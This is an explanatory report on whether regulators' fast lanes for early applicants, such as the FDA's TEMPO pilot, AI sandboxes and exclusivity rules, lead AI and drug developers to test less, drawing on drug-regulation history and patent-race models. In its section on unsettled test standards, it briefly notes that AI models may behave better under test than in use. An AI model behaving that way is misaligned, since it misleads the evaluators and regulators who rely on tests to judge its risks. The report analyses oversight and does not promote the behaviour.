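# Do regulatory fast lanes for early applicants push AI developers to cut safety corners?

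## What is a regulatory fast lane, and how could it lead to less testing?

A regulatory fast lane is an advantage that a regulator gives to only some applicants. Often the regulator promises to decide sooner than usual. It may also drop a requirement, leave it in law but decline to enforce it (enforcement discretion), or let selected firms operate for a limited time under relaxed rules and close supervision (a regulatory sandbox). Or it may grant a period, usually called exclusivity, in which it will not approve certain competing products.

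Drug companies have had fast lanes for decades, and regulators are beginning to offer them to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The worry is that a developer may test less in order to file early enough to get the advantage. Whether it does depends a good deal on the details of the lane, which make sense only when compared with the ordinary procedure that the lane shortens.

That procedure is premarket approval, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has agreed. The best-known regulator of this kind is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides on medicines and the riskiest medical devices. Under the FDA's *Development & Approval Process* for drugs, the company tests its drug and then sends the agency the evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA says its drug center does not test the drugs itself. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and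 other scientists at the agency review the data and the proposed label, and they approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks. For devices that sustain life or carry serious risks, the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* rules work in much the same way, but start with an administrative check. If an application lacks an item on the checklist, the agency refuses to file it and does not start the detailed scientific review. The entry standard is the evidence that an application must contain before the regulator will accept it.

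Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation, in which the regulator makes the firm test and can use the results to stop it from going further. Many other rules require tests or keep firms out of a market without linking the two. Linking them gives firms a reason to test more, because a firm would usually be willing to launch on weaker evidence than the regulator wants. Most of the system's cost comes from the tests, and little from the official decision, so testing is the obvious place for a firm in a hurry to look for savings.

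### Four ways to fill a lane

Some fast lanes have room for every applicant, while others have a limited number of places, or slots, or stay open for a limited time. In a limited lane, the regulator needs a rule for who gets a slot.

The simplest rule rewards whoever files first. A 1984 US law created such a rule for generic drugs. The first manufacturer to challenge a listed patent on a brand-name drug can win 180 days in which the FDA approves no later generic version. For years the FDA required the challenger to be sued and to win the case, and only three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. After court rulings in 1998, a challenger only had to be the first to submit a "substantially complete" application, and more than 60 applications won exclusivity over the next few years. The FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003) reports that applicants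 or their representatives camped beside an FDA building for between one day and more than three weeks, until the property owners banned the lines. The agency responded by treating everyone who filed on the first day as joint first, because it saw no public health reason to reward a lead of minutes or seconds.

The camping is good evidence that firms will go to some trouble for a slot, but not that they test less. In most of these contests the law fixed the earliest filing date years ahead, so a firm could finish its studies before joining the line. A first filer also forfeits its eligibility for exclusivity if, among other things, it then fails to obtain tentative approval or to market the drug (Brennan 2017, *180-Day Exclusivity for Generics*).

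A regulator can instead give the slot to the first applicant it approves, as FDA guidance provides for certain generics of drugs that have too little competition. This reduces the advantage of filing a weak application early. Under a first-to-file rule, a weak application that meets the entry standard keeps its place while the firm repairs it, but if the slot depends on approval, the regulator's questions slow the firm down and could let a competitor get approved first. The FDA reports that incomplete, inconsistent or badly organized device applications have led to delays and denials.

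The regulator can instead admit everyone who meets the conditions before a closing date. Applicants then don't lose out if a rival is faster, but they can still run out of time. A developer that needs two more months of testing but has only one left must skip some of it or miss the fast lane. This pressure affects only developers who would finish testing close to the deadline.

Lastly, the regulator can choose which applicants enter the lane, as the FDA does in its pilot for digital health devices. More testing helps an applicant if officials choose by the strength of the evidence, but if they fill places as acceptable applications arrive, the lane is effectively first to file.

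A reward is order-dependent when an applicant is less likely to win it if a rival files or finishes first. Slots for the first to file and the first approved are order-dependent by definition. Slots with only a closing date are not order-dependent, and slots whose recipients are hand-picked may or may not be.

### From a slot to a harmed user

For a fast lane to hurt anyone by way of thinner testing, five things have to be true:

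1. The slot is worth enough to change a developer's plans.
2. Delay lowers the developer's chance of winning it.
3. Safety testing is what delays filing. If the developer is really waiting for the product to work, or for a hospital to sign a contract, it gains no time by cutting tests.
4. The entry standard does not catch the thinner application.
5. The faults that the missing tests would have found reach users.

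The probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 33 percent chance. (The 80 percent is made up to show how fast the product shrinks.) This also helps anyone designing a lane, who needs to reliably break only one step.

A faster review does not necessarily give a company a new reason to cut testing. Suppose a company has built software that reads heart scans and thinks it needs eight months of testing. Standard review takes ten months, so the software goes on sale after 18. If the regulator offers a six-month review to every product of this kind, with no cap on applicants and no closing date, the software goes on sale after 14 months. Cutting testing to seven months would gain the company one month of sales, the same as under standard review.

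The incentive changes if only the first applicant gets the six-month review and the company expects a rival to file after seven and a half months. If the company stops testing at seven months, it files first and sells from month 13. If it finishes its tests, it files second, waits the full ten months and sells from month 18. The last month of testing now delays sales by five months, so the company may well decide to skip it.

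Six and ten months are the FDA's real targets, for priority review and standard review of drugs. Real priority review looks like the first version of the case. Officials decide for every application whether the drug would be a significant improvement, and a rival's filing date does not come into it. According to the FDA's *Priority Review* page, the designation does not affect the length of the clinical trials, the standard for approval or the quality of evidence the agency requires. That is a description of the rules and not of how companies behave, but these rules give a company little reason to hurry. (Vouchers, which a company can win with one drug and use on another, complicate the picture.)

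Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure that researchers can observe earlier than the outcome patients care about. For example, tumor growth can stand in for survival. A company in the program may submit less evidence without cutting corners, because the official standard requires less. Anyone comparing fast-lane products with ordinary ones has to distinguish this lower requirement from a developer's decision to test less than it should.

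### Where safety can be lost

Someone who finds more injuries from fast-lane products still has to work out whether the failure was in the developer's testing, the regulator's review, or the follow-up after release.

The five steps concern pre-submission testing, the work a developer does before it files. Reviewers work from the developer's data, so if nobody ran a test, they may notice that it's missing but can't run it themselves. They can only refuse the application or ask for more data.

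Even when a company submits complete and honestly collected data, reviewers who have six months instead of ten may miss a warning sign in it. A shorter review doesn't necessarily mean fewer hours of work, though, because the FDA says that a priority designation directs attention and resources to the application. Hiring more reviewers might fix the problem of rushed reviews, but it wouldn't do anything about tests that a developer never ran.

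Regulators often approve a product on the understanding that the company will study it further after release, but this follow-up is weaker than official plans suggest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of these commitments for the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85, or 31 percent, and had submitted another eight for agency review. A regulator that saves time by postponing tests until after release should expect that some of them won't be completed.

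### Why the evidence comes from drugs, and how far it carries

Fast lanes for AI are too new to provide much evidence, but drug regulation has a very long record. The features that Carpenter and Ezell think make drug approval workable also make it easy to study. The regulated product is a named molecule, and the regulator knows who the firms are. A company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, so officials can see that a trial is taking place. The main dangers, such as liver damage, are familiar, and there are established ways to measure them and estimate their likelihood.

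Drug companies also have a reason to behave well that AI developers may or may not share. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals from the same agency. A good reputation with that agency can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. A large AI company that releases a new model every few months might reason the same way. A start-up with one product and a year of funding has fewer future approvals at stake, so data drawn mostly from established drug companies could understate how strongly it would respond to a fast-lane slot.

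AI products also change after release. The developer or a customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or build it into software that lets it do more, and either step can alter its risks. A regulator may have full information about the original model when it makes its decision, yet never see the modified one. It is also unclear how much modification makes a new product that needs a new approval. For the five steps, this probably means more haste, because a software company can justify filing an early version by planning to fix the faults in an update, while a drug company can't patch a molecule.

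Test standards are unsettled too. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell described the evaluation of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, as largely unstandardized. A common method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior. It is biased toward dangers that people have already imagined, much as the financial stress tests before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better under test than in use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, states that there is still no common measure of when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed set of safeguards to match. This affects the fourth step, because it is hard to spot a file with too little test evidence when there is no agreement on what a complete file should contain.

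The largest difference is that frontier models in the United States face no general approval requirement. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. New state laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

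How the order works in practice is less clear than its text. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview at the government's request, and the broad launch waited for approval, which Axios reported on July 8. Whether or not this amounts to licensing, a company planning a launch could hardly ignore it. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether an early applicant gains anything.

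How much time a fast lane saves depends on how long applicants would otherwise wait. Developers of medical AI have to wait for FDA review; *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the agency had approved over 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024. For frontier models, the wait is short, informal, or absent, but that could change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants an FDA-style approval system for it, as Shibu (2026) reported in October in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. *Certified Safe* also argues for requiring approval of frontier models, once regulators have done some groundwork.

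Carpenter and Ezell are more hesitant because they doubt that a regulator could enforce rigorous testing yet, and they see no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk to test against. But they do not call approval for AI impossible, and they note that drug regulation developed slowly. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not keep new drugs off the market. Premarket review became a requirement in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. If AI regulation follows a similar path, its first entry standards will probably be loose, and a slot for the earliest applicant would do the most damage during that period.

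## Which AI fast lanes exist, and does applying early win a place?

Regulators who favor early applicants usually have a good reason. The first company to bring in a new kind of product has to find out, at its own expense, what evidence the regulator wants. The officials may not know either, and may ask for one study, decide that it addresses the wrong question and ask for another. Later companies can see from the first approval which tests were enough. If they get this knowledge free, every company has a reason to let someone else go first.

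Something similar is happening in medicine with generative AI (systems that compose text, speech or images). MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none built on generative AI, according to a government spokesperson. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the outlet that many companies were sticking to products outside the FDA's rules until the agency clarified its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Giese (2026) expects the first few generative AI applications to be slow and hard, and later ones to get easier as more reviewers learn the technology and public precedents build up. Giese's firm sells help with such applications, so he has some interest in presenting them as hard, but older data on devices also support his prediction.

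*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ariel Dora Stern, 2017) uses FDA approval records for high-risk medical devices to compare the first product in each category with those that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found instead that early movers got through review faster.

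Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. The pioneers seem to have waited longer because the agency had not yet decided what it wanted, rather than because new technology takes longer to understand. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with their finding a long wait harder to afford.

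This is a decent argument for compensating pioneers, but a weaker one for making them race. A regulator could help the maker of any first-of-its-kind product, whenever it files, or write the guidelines sooner, which would shorten the wait for everyone. Stern measured time in review, so her study doesn't show whether pioneers tested more or less than followers before filing.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

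The FDA now runs a fast lane called TEMPO for digital health devices, including AI, with a limited number of slots. *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA's official notice of December 8, 2025, sets out the terms. TEMPO works together with ACCESS, a payment program in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. ACCESS makes recurring payments, tied to measurable results, to organizations that manage patients' chronic conditions.

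A TEMPO participant can offer a device for improving those results without the usual authorization because the FDA chooses not to enforce that requirement. The agency may also decline to enforce its rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review boards, depending on what the company requests and what the two agree on. The relief covers only patients in ACCESS, so a company still needs authorization to sell the same device elsewhere for the same purpose.

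In exchange, the company collects data on how the device performs with real patients, shares them with the FDA and later uses them to apply for authorization. The FDA offers "sprint" discussions to settle a specific question within a set time, such as 45 days. It makes no promise about its decision and warns that the pilot data may not be enough.

Much of the evidence therefore arrives after patients have started using the product. *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, the consultancy where Giese is a partner, says the pilot "reorders the work rather than removing it." As under accelerated approval, a participant with little proof of effectiveness may still be following the rules.

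The FDA expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or about 40 in all:

- early cardio-kidney-metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- cardio-kidney-metabolic conditions, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression and anxiety

The cap may not be permanent. Jacobs and Bernstein write in the FDA training slides *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* that the agency plans to limit participation "initially."

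#### What an applicant has to show

According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, a company starts its application by emailing a statement of interest. The statement must identify the company and the device, describe the proposed use and ask for enforcement discretion. The company may add a summary of its safety evidence, but the FDA does not require one at this stage.

The FDA then writes to some applicants for more information. It lists as helpful data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and grounds for reasonably expecting that patients could benefit. The list also includes a plan for reducing risks and monitoring performance, goals for patient outcomes, a timetable for the later application, and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on injuries and newly discovered risks.

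This is a real entry standard, but a loose one. The notice describes types of information that "may be helpful" but sets no minimum sample size or study design, so a company can't tell from it whether it needs to run another study. The FDA generally expects participants to have a compliant quality management system (a company's procedures for designing, making and correcting a product), but it does not intend to ask for detailed documents on that system while it chooses participants.

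The FDA relies more on keeping dangerous products out. It will not select a device with a potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. Those conditions limit the damage a missing test could do. But they depend on officials judging the risk correctly before the evidence is complete, and a company that has tested little may not know all the risks itself.

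#### Does filing early help?

The FDA began accepting statements on January 2, 2026. It set no closing date, but its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* initially encouraged companies to file before March 2, when the agency planned to start sending follow-up requests. Jacobs and Bernstein told manufacturers that they "should endeavor" to meet that date. By July the FDA had removed the encouragement from its main page and said it would keep considering statements and sending requests.

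Some lawyers presented the opening to their clients as a contest. McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* carried the subtitle "The race for digital health access is on." Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* warned of a "tight timeframe" and said statements were due on January 2, which was actually the day the FDA started accepting them. It also gave the wrong year. Companies respond to the deadline they believe applies, so a client who believed the alert would have felt more pressure than the rules created.

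Under the rules, filing first does not earn a place. The FDA says it will consider, among other things, the risks and potential benefits to patients, the company's plans for collecting data and how well the device fits the outcomes that ACCESS measures. It also wants manufacturers of all sizes, types and levels of maturity. The tenth large company to apply with a diabetes app might therefore lose out to a start-up that filed months later.

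Still, the FDA selects participants a few at a time, and once an area has its ten, a later applicant with a better product may not get in. TEMPO is therefore weakly order-dependent, and becomes more so as it fills. A company that takes two more months to test loses little when 36 of the 40 slots are open, but could miss out on a place when only one slot is left in its area.

At the start of September, eight months after it opened, the pilot had four participants. That looks like plenty of room, unless the FDA already has enough strong applicants to fill the remaining places. To tell whether early applicants had done better, an outsider would need the number of applications and the filing dates of the companies that did and did not get in.

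Even a hurried company can send the first email in January without safety data, keep testing, and submit the results when the FDA asks for them. The pressure to cut testing short comes later, if the FDA asks before the tests are done. The notice sets no deadline for a reply, but a company that sees the slots in its area filling up may decide to send whatever results it has. A fast lane with the same 40 slots that required a complete application on the first day would probably do more to shorten testing.

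Under the two-stage process, a company also gains no advantage by applying with only an idea. The FDA says the pilot is for finished devices, and that a concept that hasn't been fully built may not be a good candidate until it is closer to ready. A developer can apply early, but it still has to build the product before it can use its place.

#### Who got in

The FDA (2026) named its first participant on July 22, more than six months after filing opened. It chose Dexcom, an established maker of glucose sensors. Dexcom's program combines glucose readings with AI-generated insights for people with or at risk of diabetes, and it covers two of the four clinical areas.

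On August 5 the FDA added Cadence, whose HypertensionOS software proposes starting or changing blood pressure drugs. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that two mental health companies had joined by August 21. SonderMind offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic offers Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment, by telephone. No company had yet joined for musculoskeletal pain.

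Sources disagree on how many of the four use generative AI. Limbic's product clearly does. Becker's Behavioral Health also counts Cadence, but Innolitics describes the dosing logic of Cadence's HypertensionOS as fixed rules, with a clinician reviewing each proposal. Both could be right if Cadence uses generative AI in another part of its service. Giese describes Dexcom's insights as generative and Cadence's system as driven by an algorithm.

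These companies applied with products that had already been tried. Cadence, for example, had been monitoring patients remotely since 2021, and its medical practice was already adjusting their drugs under agreed protocols. A study of 23,638 patients in its program found that the share with blood pressure at goal rose from 21.5 to 36.6 percent. Innolitics points out that the study had no control group, so some of those patients might have improved anyway. The upper blood pressure reading fell by an average of 7 points and the lower by 5 after 30 weeks, according to MedTech Dive.

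Limbic had published the most, including seven peer-reviewed papers. Giese describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a session with a human therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's layer of safety and clinical checks added. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led the session. The models with Limbic's layer averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, against 3.2 for the models without it, and also outscored the human therapists.

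That is better evidence than a company would need for an email to the FDA, but it covers single sessions with volunteers and does little to show whether depressed patients recover. Limbic also reported that the component that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or danger to others scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. Limbic excludes patients with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia and several other conditions. Licensed clinicians supervise everyone else and receive safety alerts. These precautions matter a great deal if the detector misses signs of risk.

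The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for the uses in the pilot. Officials looked at safety and the prospect of benefit. Giese goes further than the agency, reading Limbic's selection as the FDA's agreement that there was enough clinical evidence to put the device on the market.

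The first four selections give no sign that rushing helped applicants win a place. But four is a small sample, and it excludes any applicants that rushed and were rejected. If an accepted product skipped a test, any resulting harm may take a year or more to appear.

The pioneers may also be helping the FDA learn, as Stern's device makers did, but through their work with patients and data rather than a long review. On August 18, while it was admitting its first participants, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to assess generative AI devices before and after release. Experience from the pilot could inform guidance that every later developer can use. The FDA would then have gained useful knowledge by granting the slots, though it could have learned the same from developers who applied in any order.

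### Regulatory sandboxes

Most AI sandboxes choose applicants on grounds other than how early they apply, even though places are limited. A sandbox usually admits fewer firms than a normal market because officials have to supervise them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The deadline was August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved it to August 2027. Developers can build and test a system in a sandbox under an agreed plan, with advice from the authorities. If they follow the plan in good faith, the authorities will not fine them for breaking the Act, but the developers remain liable for harm to others. They leave with a report on what they did. The bodies that later check the product should take this report into account, and it may speed up their check.

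Small companies and start-ups get priority access if they meet the conditions, so a start-up that files in June can come ahead of a large company that filed in May. The Act also requires national authorities to keep up with demand for places. If an authority falls behind and admits eligible start-ups in the order they apply, getting a place in its sandbox could in practice depend on applying early.

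Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, authorized a sandbox for testing AI systems. An accepted company can test a system without certain state licenses or authorizations for up to 36 months, which the state can extend for good cause. Applicants must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would limit harm. The law doesn't set a number of slots or give preference to the first applicant. It also sets no standard for how much testing is enough, so a good deal depends on the officials who read the applications.

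Utah passed an earlier law, in 2024, that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiate with companies one at a time. An agreement can reduce penalties or adapt state rules for a limited test, which could originally last 12 months and be extended once for another 12. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that the likely benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor those risks.

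A Utah agreement, announced in January 2026, lets Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handled that class on its own. Being early got Doctronic into the market, but it had to produce some evidence before its system could renew prescriptions without this review.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the federal SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask for federal rules to be waived or changed for two years, with renewals that could extend the relief to ten. Applicants would have to identify foreseeable risks and say how they would reduce them. The bill is only a proposal, so companies cannot apply under it. A ten-year waiver would be very valuable, but the bill does not cap the number of companies, so granting one firm a waiver would not leave fewer for others.

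The United Kingdom has a working program and a proposal, the AI Growth Lab, which the government put forward in October 2025 with a request for evidence on how to design it. The Lab would temporarily relax selected rules for supervised AI tests across different industries, while keeping protections such as safety and workers' rights. The proposal did not specify the number of places or how firms would get them, so it is not yet known whether applying early would help.

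The UK medicines and devices regulator has run the AI Airlock, a programme for medical AI, since 2024. The programme took five products in its first round and seven in its second. Companies apply within a set window, and the regulator chooses among them. Participants work with officials on difficult questions, such as how to detect a model's errors, but they get no exemption from the ordinary rules for selling a device. The application deadline could rush a company that is nearly ready, but the company would have little reason to skip safety tests to meet it, since testing is most of what the Airlock offers.

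Two other arrangements come up later: the US government's early access to frontier models and Germany's fast track for health apps.

None of these AI sandboxes has run long enough to show how it affects safety. The UK financial regulator's sandbox has a longer record, having opened in 2016. The regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) could compare the funding of firms that had entered with that of firms that had not. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 percent and its probability of raising any by about 50 percent. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

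The researchers attribute this partly to investors learning more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs. A slot can therefore be worth money, which is the first of the five steps from a fast lane to a harmed user. But the researchers did not measure whether customers lost money, whether products failed more often or whether firms had tested less before applying. Entering a sandbox may make a firm more attractive to investors for reasons unrelated to safety.

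### The lanes side by side

The entries for the two proposals describe what their sponsors put forward, and the final terms could differ.

| Lane | Benefit | Slots | Time limit | Entry standard | Order-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's TEMPO | Use in ACCESS without prior authorization | About 10 in each of 4 areas | No closing date; FDA discusses a timetable with each firm | Finished device, no potential for serious risk; safety data at the second stage | Weakly: FDA selects, but areas can fill |
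| EU AI Act sandboxes | Supervised testing, advice, protection from fines under the Act | Each state decides | Depends on the project | Published eligibility and selection criteria, agreed test plan | Not by rule; small firms have priority |
| Texas sandbox | Testing without certain state authorizations | No number in the law | 36 months, extendable | Description, impact assessment, plan to limit harm | Not by rule |
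| Utah agreements | Reduced penalties or adapted state rules | No number in the law | 12 months, one extension, under the 2024 law | Expertise, money, likely benefit, monitoring plan | No; officials negotiate each agreement |
| US SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waived or changed federal rules | No cap | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | List of foreseeable risks and plan to reduce them | No |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Temporary relief from selected rules | Undecided | Temporary; length undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
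| UK AI Airlock | Help with testing and regulatory questions | 5, then 7 | Set application window and test period | Medical AI that raises a difficult regulatory question | No; the regulator chooses after the window closes |

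## What does patent-race theory predict about testing time?

Patents give inventors a reason to hurry because the winner of a patent race takes most of the reward, while the loser may get nothing for equally good work. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, describes the worry that rewarding the first to file leads inventors to rush to file and refine their inventions less.

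Economists have been modeling patent races since the 1970s. In most of the early models, a firm either succeeds or fails, and the prize is the same however carefully it worked. These models predict speed, but they can't settle how racing affects testing time because they leave no room to refine an invention. Predicting quality requires a model in which an invention improves while its owner waits.

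### Paying to finish sooner

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, studied identical firms competing for a single prize. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend, x, and the money buys a success rate, h(x), which is roughly the chance of finishing in the next month if the firm hasn't finished yet. The chance of having finished by month t is

1 − e^(−h(x)t)

so a firm with a rate of 0.1 takes ten months on average. A firm's chance of finishing first is its share of everyone's combined rate:

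h₁ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

A firm with twice its only rival's rate therefore wins two times out of three. Each firm chooses x to make its expected profit as large as possible:

(V/r) × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

Here V is the steady income that the winner receives forever, r is the interest rate, and a is the combined success rate of the firm's rivals. Loury found that when more firms compete, each spends less because it is less likely to earn the money back. The first success still comes earlier because more firms are trying. Two firms with a success rate of 0.1 per month each would produce a winner after five months on average, while three firms with a rate of 0.08 each would take just over four.

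Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation with the same main title, changed how the firms pay. A firm in their model pays a fixed cost F at the start, and then x per month until somebody wins. With V now standing for a single payment to the winner, expected profit becomes

(V × h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. A strong rival still reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it also tends to end the race early, which stops the spending. A firm is more willing to take on a high monthly budget if it will probably pay it for only a few months. A testing team on monthly salaries looks more like Lee and Wilde's case, and a clinical trial that the developer has paid for in advance looks more like Loury's.

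The two models' predictions differ on spending per firm, but in both, more competition makes the first success come sooner. Each firm in both models also spends more than would be best for society, because part of what it gains is a prize that a rival would otherwise have won.

Neither result is about quality. A developer that doubled its testing team and finished the same tests in half the time would be racing in Loury's sense, with no loss to its users. So if a fast lane makes developers file earlier, they may have cut tests or spent more money to finish them sooner.

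### A lead can end the race

In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, no firm can ever be ahead, because one that has worked for a year without success has the same chance of succeeding next month as one that started yesterday. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is hardly a race, and they built models in which past work improves a firm's chances.

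The simplest model has two firms that can only work at one speed, and a prize large enough to make the race profitable for one of them but not both. A firm's chance of success rises with its experience, so it expects to lose money at first and make it back later. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other never enters.

Since both firms gain experience at the same speed, the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race pays off even against a competitor. From then on the leader won't quit, so the follower, which would still expect a loss, must drop out. A follower that foresees this has no reason to spend anything in the meantime, so it gives up right away, even though it would have had a reasonable chance of winning by luck.

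The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore also studied a race in which each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It knows what its rival did in the previous period but not what the rival is doing now.

If the follower is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If the two are level and close enough to the end, both run at full speed. If the follower is one step behind, it sometimes drops out and sometimes runs at full speed, and the leader sometimes runs at full speed in case the follower does.

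A larger prize makes both firms hurry more in a close race, but it makes no difference once the gap is two steps. Suppose the leader has one step left, the follower has two, the prize is V, and a double step costs c. The leader then takes the slow option with probability 2c/V. If c is 12, the leader takes the fast option 52 percent of the time for a prize of 50 and 76 percent for a prize of 100.

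A slot offered when one developer is well ahead might therefore cause no rush, but only if the developers know who is ahead. The longer a firm takes to learn what its rival is doing, the better the follower's chance of overtaking the leader, and a developer may know little about how far a competitor's unpublished tests have got. In another of the models, a follower can also get ahead by luck, if it happens to make an early discovery first, and drive the former leader out of the race.

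A lane with several slots adds a further complication, because a developer that can't come first may still hope to come fifth. The result also concerns speed rather than testing. The leader slows down to save money, and nothing in the model makes it spend the extra time on better tests, although it could.

### When waiting improves the work

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) assume that quality improves with time. Their examples include a software company that could launch now or check for bugs first, and a drug company deciding how many tests to run before it applies for approval. More tests make the drug safer and approval more likely, but they give a competitor time to reach the market.

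In this model, two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random moment and keep it secret. Each decides how many months, m, to develop the idea before filing. The first to file receives L(m) and the other gets nothing. L(m) is zero for an idea filed at once and grows until some month M, after which more waiting isn't worthwhile. Neither researcher knows whether the other has even started.

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate, λ, and both researchers develop their ideas for the same length of time. Each then faces a chance of about λ per month that the other will file. One more month of work adds L′(m), the slope of L, to the prize, but with chance λ it loses the whole prize, L(m). The best moment to file is when these balance:

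L′(m) / L(m) = λ

The left side is the percentage by which another month would improve the payoff, and the right side is the percentage chance of losing it. With N researchers, the right side becomes (N − 1)λ. A researcher with no competitor would wait until month M, when further work adds nothing, but one with a competitor always files while the work is still improving.

For example, if the prize is worth m × (24 − m) after m months of work, its value peaks at 144 after 12 months, which is when a developer with no rival files. With one rival and a λ of 10 percent a month, the developer files after 6.4 months, when the prize is worth 112. With two such rivals, it files after four months, when the prize is worth 80.

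#### Does a bigger prize mean earlier filing?

If the prize doubles at every level of quality, the filing date doesn't change. The developer's potential gain and loss from waiting both double, so the ratio of L′ to L stays the same.

A flat bonus for being first, by contrast, leads developers to file earlier, because it raises the loss from waiting without raising the gain. Adding 100 to the prize at every level of quality moves the filing date in the one-rival case from 6.4 months to 3.5. A fast-lane slot is probably closer to a flat bonus, because four months' less review is worth about the same to a developer whether it tested for six months or 12, as long as the application would meet the entry standard either way.

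A reward that rises steeply with quality has the opposite effect. Bobtcheff and colleagues give the example of universities that give most weight to publications in the few leading journals. Their researchers accept the risk of being overtaken so that they can produce a paper good enough for a leading journal.

Results from other models on the effect of prize size are also mixed. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) found in *Preemption Games with Private Information* that stronger patent rights need not lead inventors to disclose more. Bobtcheff and colleagues summarize a later model by the same pair, in which weaker patents reduce competition and lead firms to file later. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more valuable slot always means less testing, or that a low-value one is harmless. It has to look at how the slot's value varies with the work behind the application.

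#### Who rushes most?

In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, a researcher who has more frequent breakthroughs spends longer on each idea than a slower rival does. If the faster researcher speeds up further, the slower one spends even less time on each idea. In the step-by-step race, by contrast, a firm that falls well behind gives up. The results differ mainly because firms in that race can see when they are losing, while a researcher who can't see a rival's progress stays in and files early. If developers hide their progress, a regulator might expect the least-tested applications to come from the weaker developers.

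Being short of money doesn't necessarily make a developer test less. In one version of the model, rough submissions take longer to get through review, so impatient researchers polish their work for longer than patient ones to avoid the delay. A start-up running out of cash might do the same if it expected the regulator to send back a thin application, but it would have no such reason to wait if it expected the application to go through.

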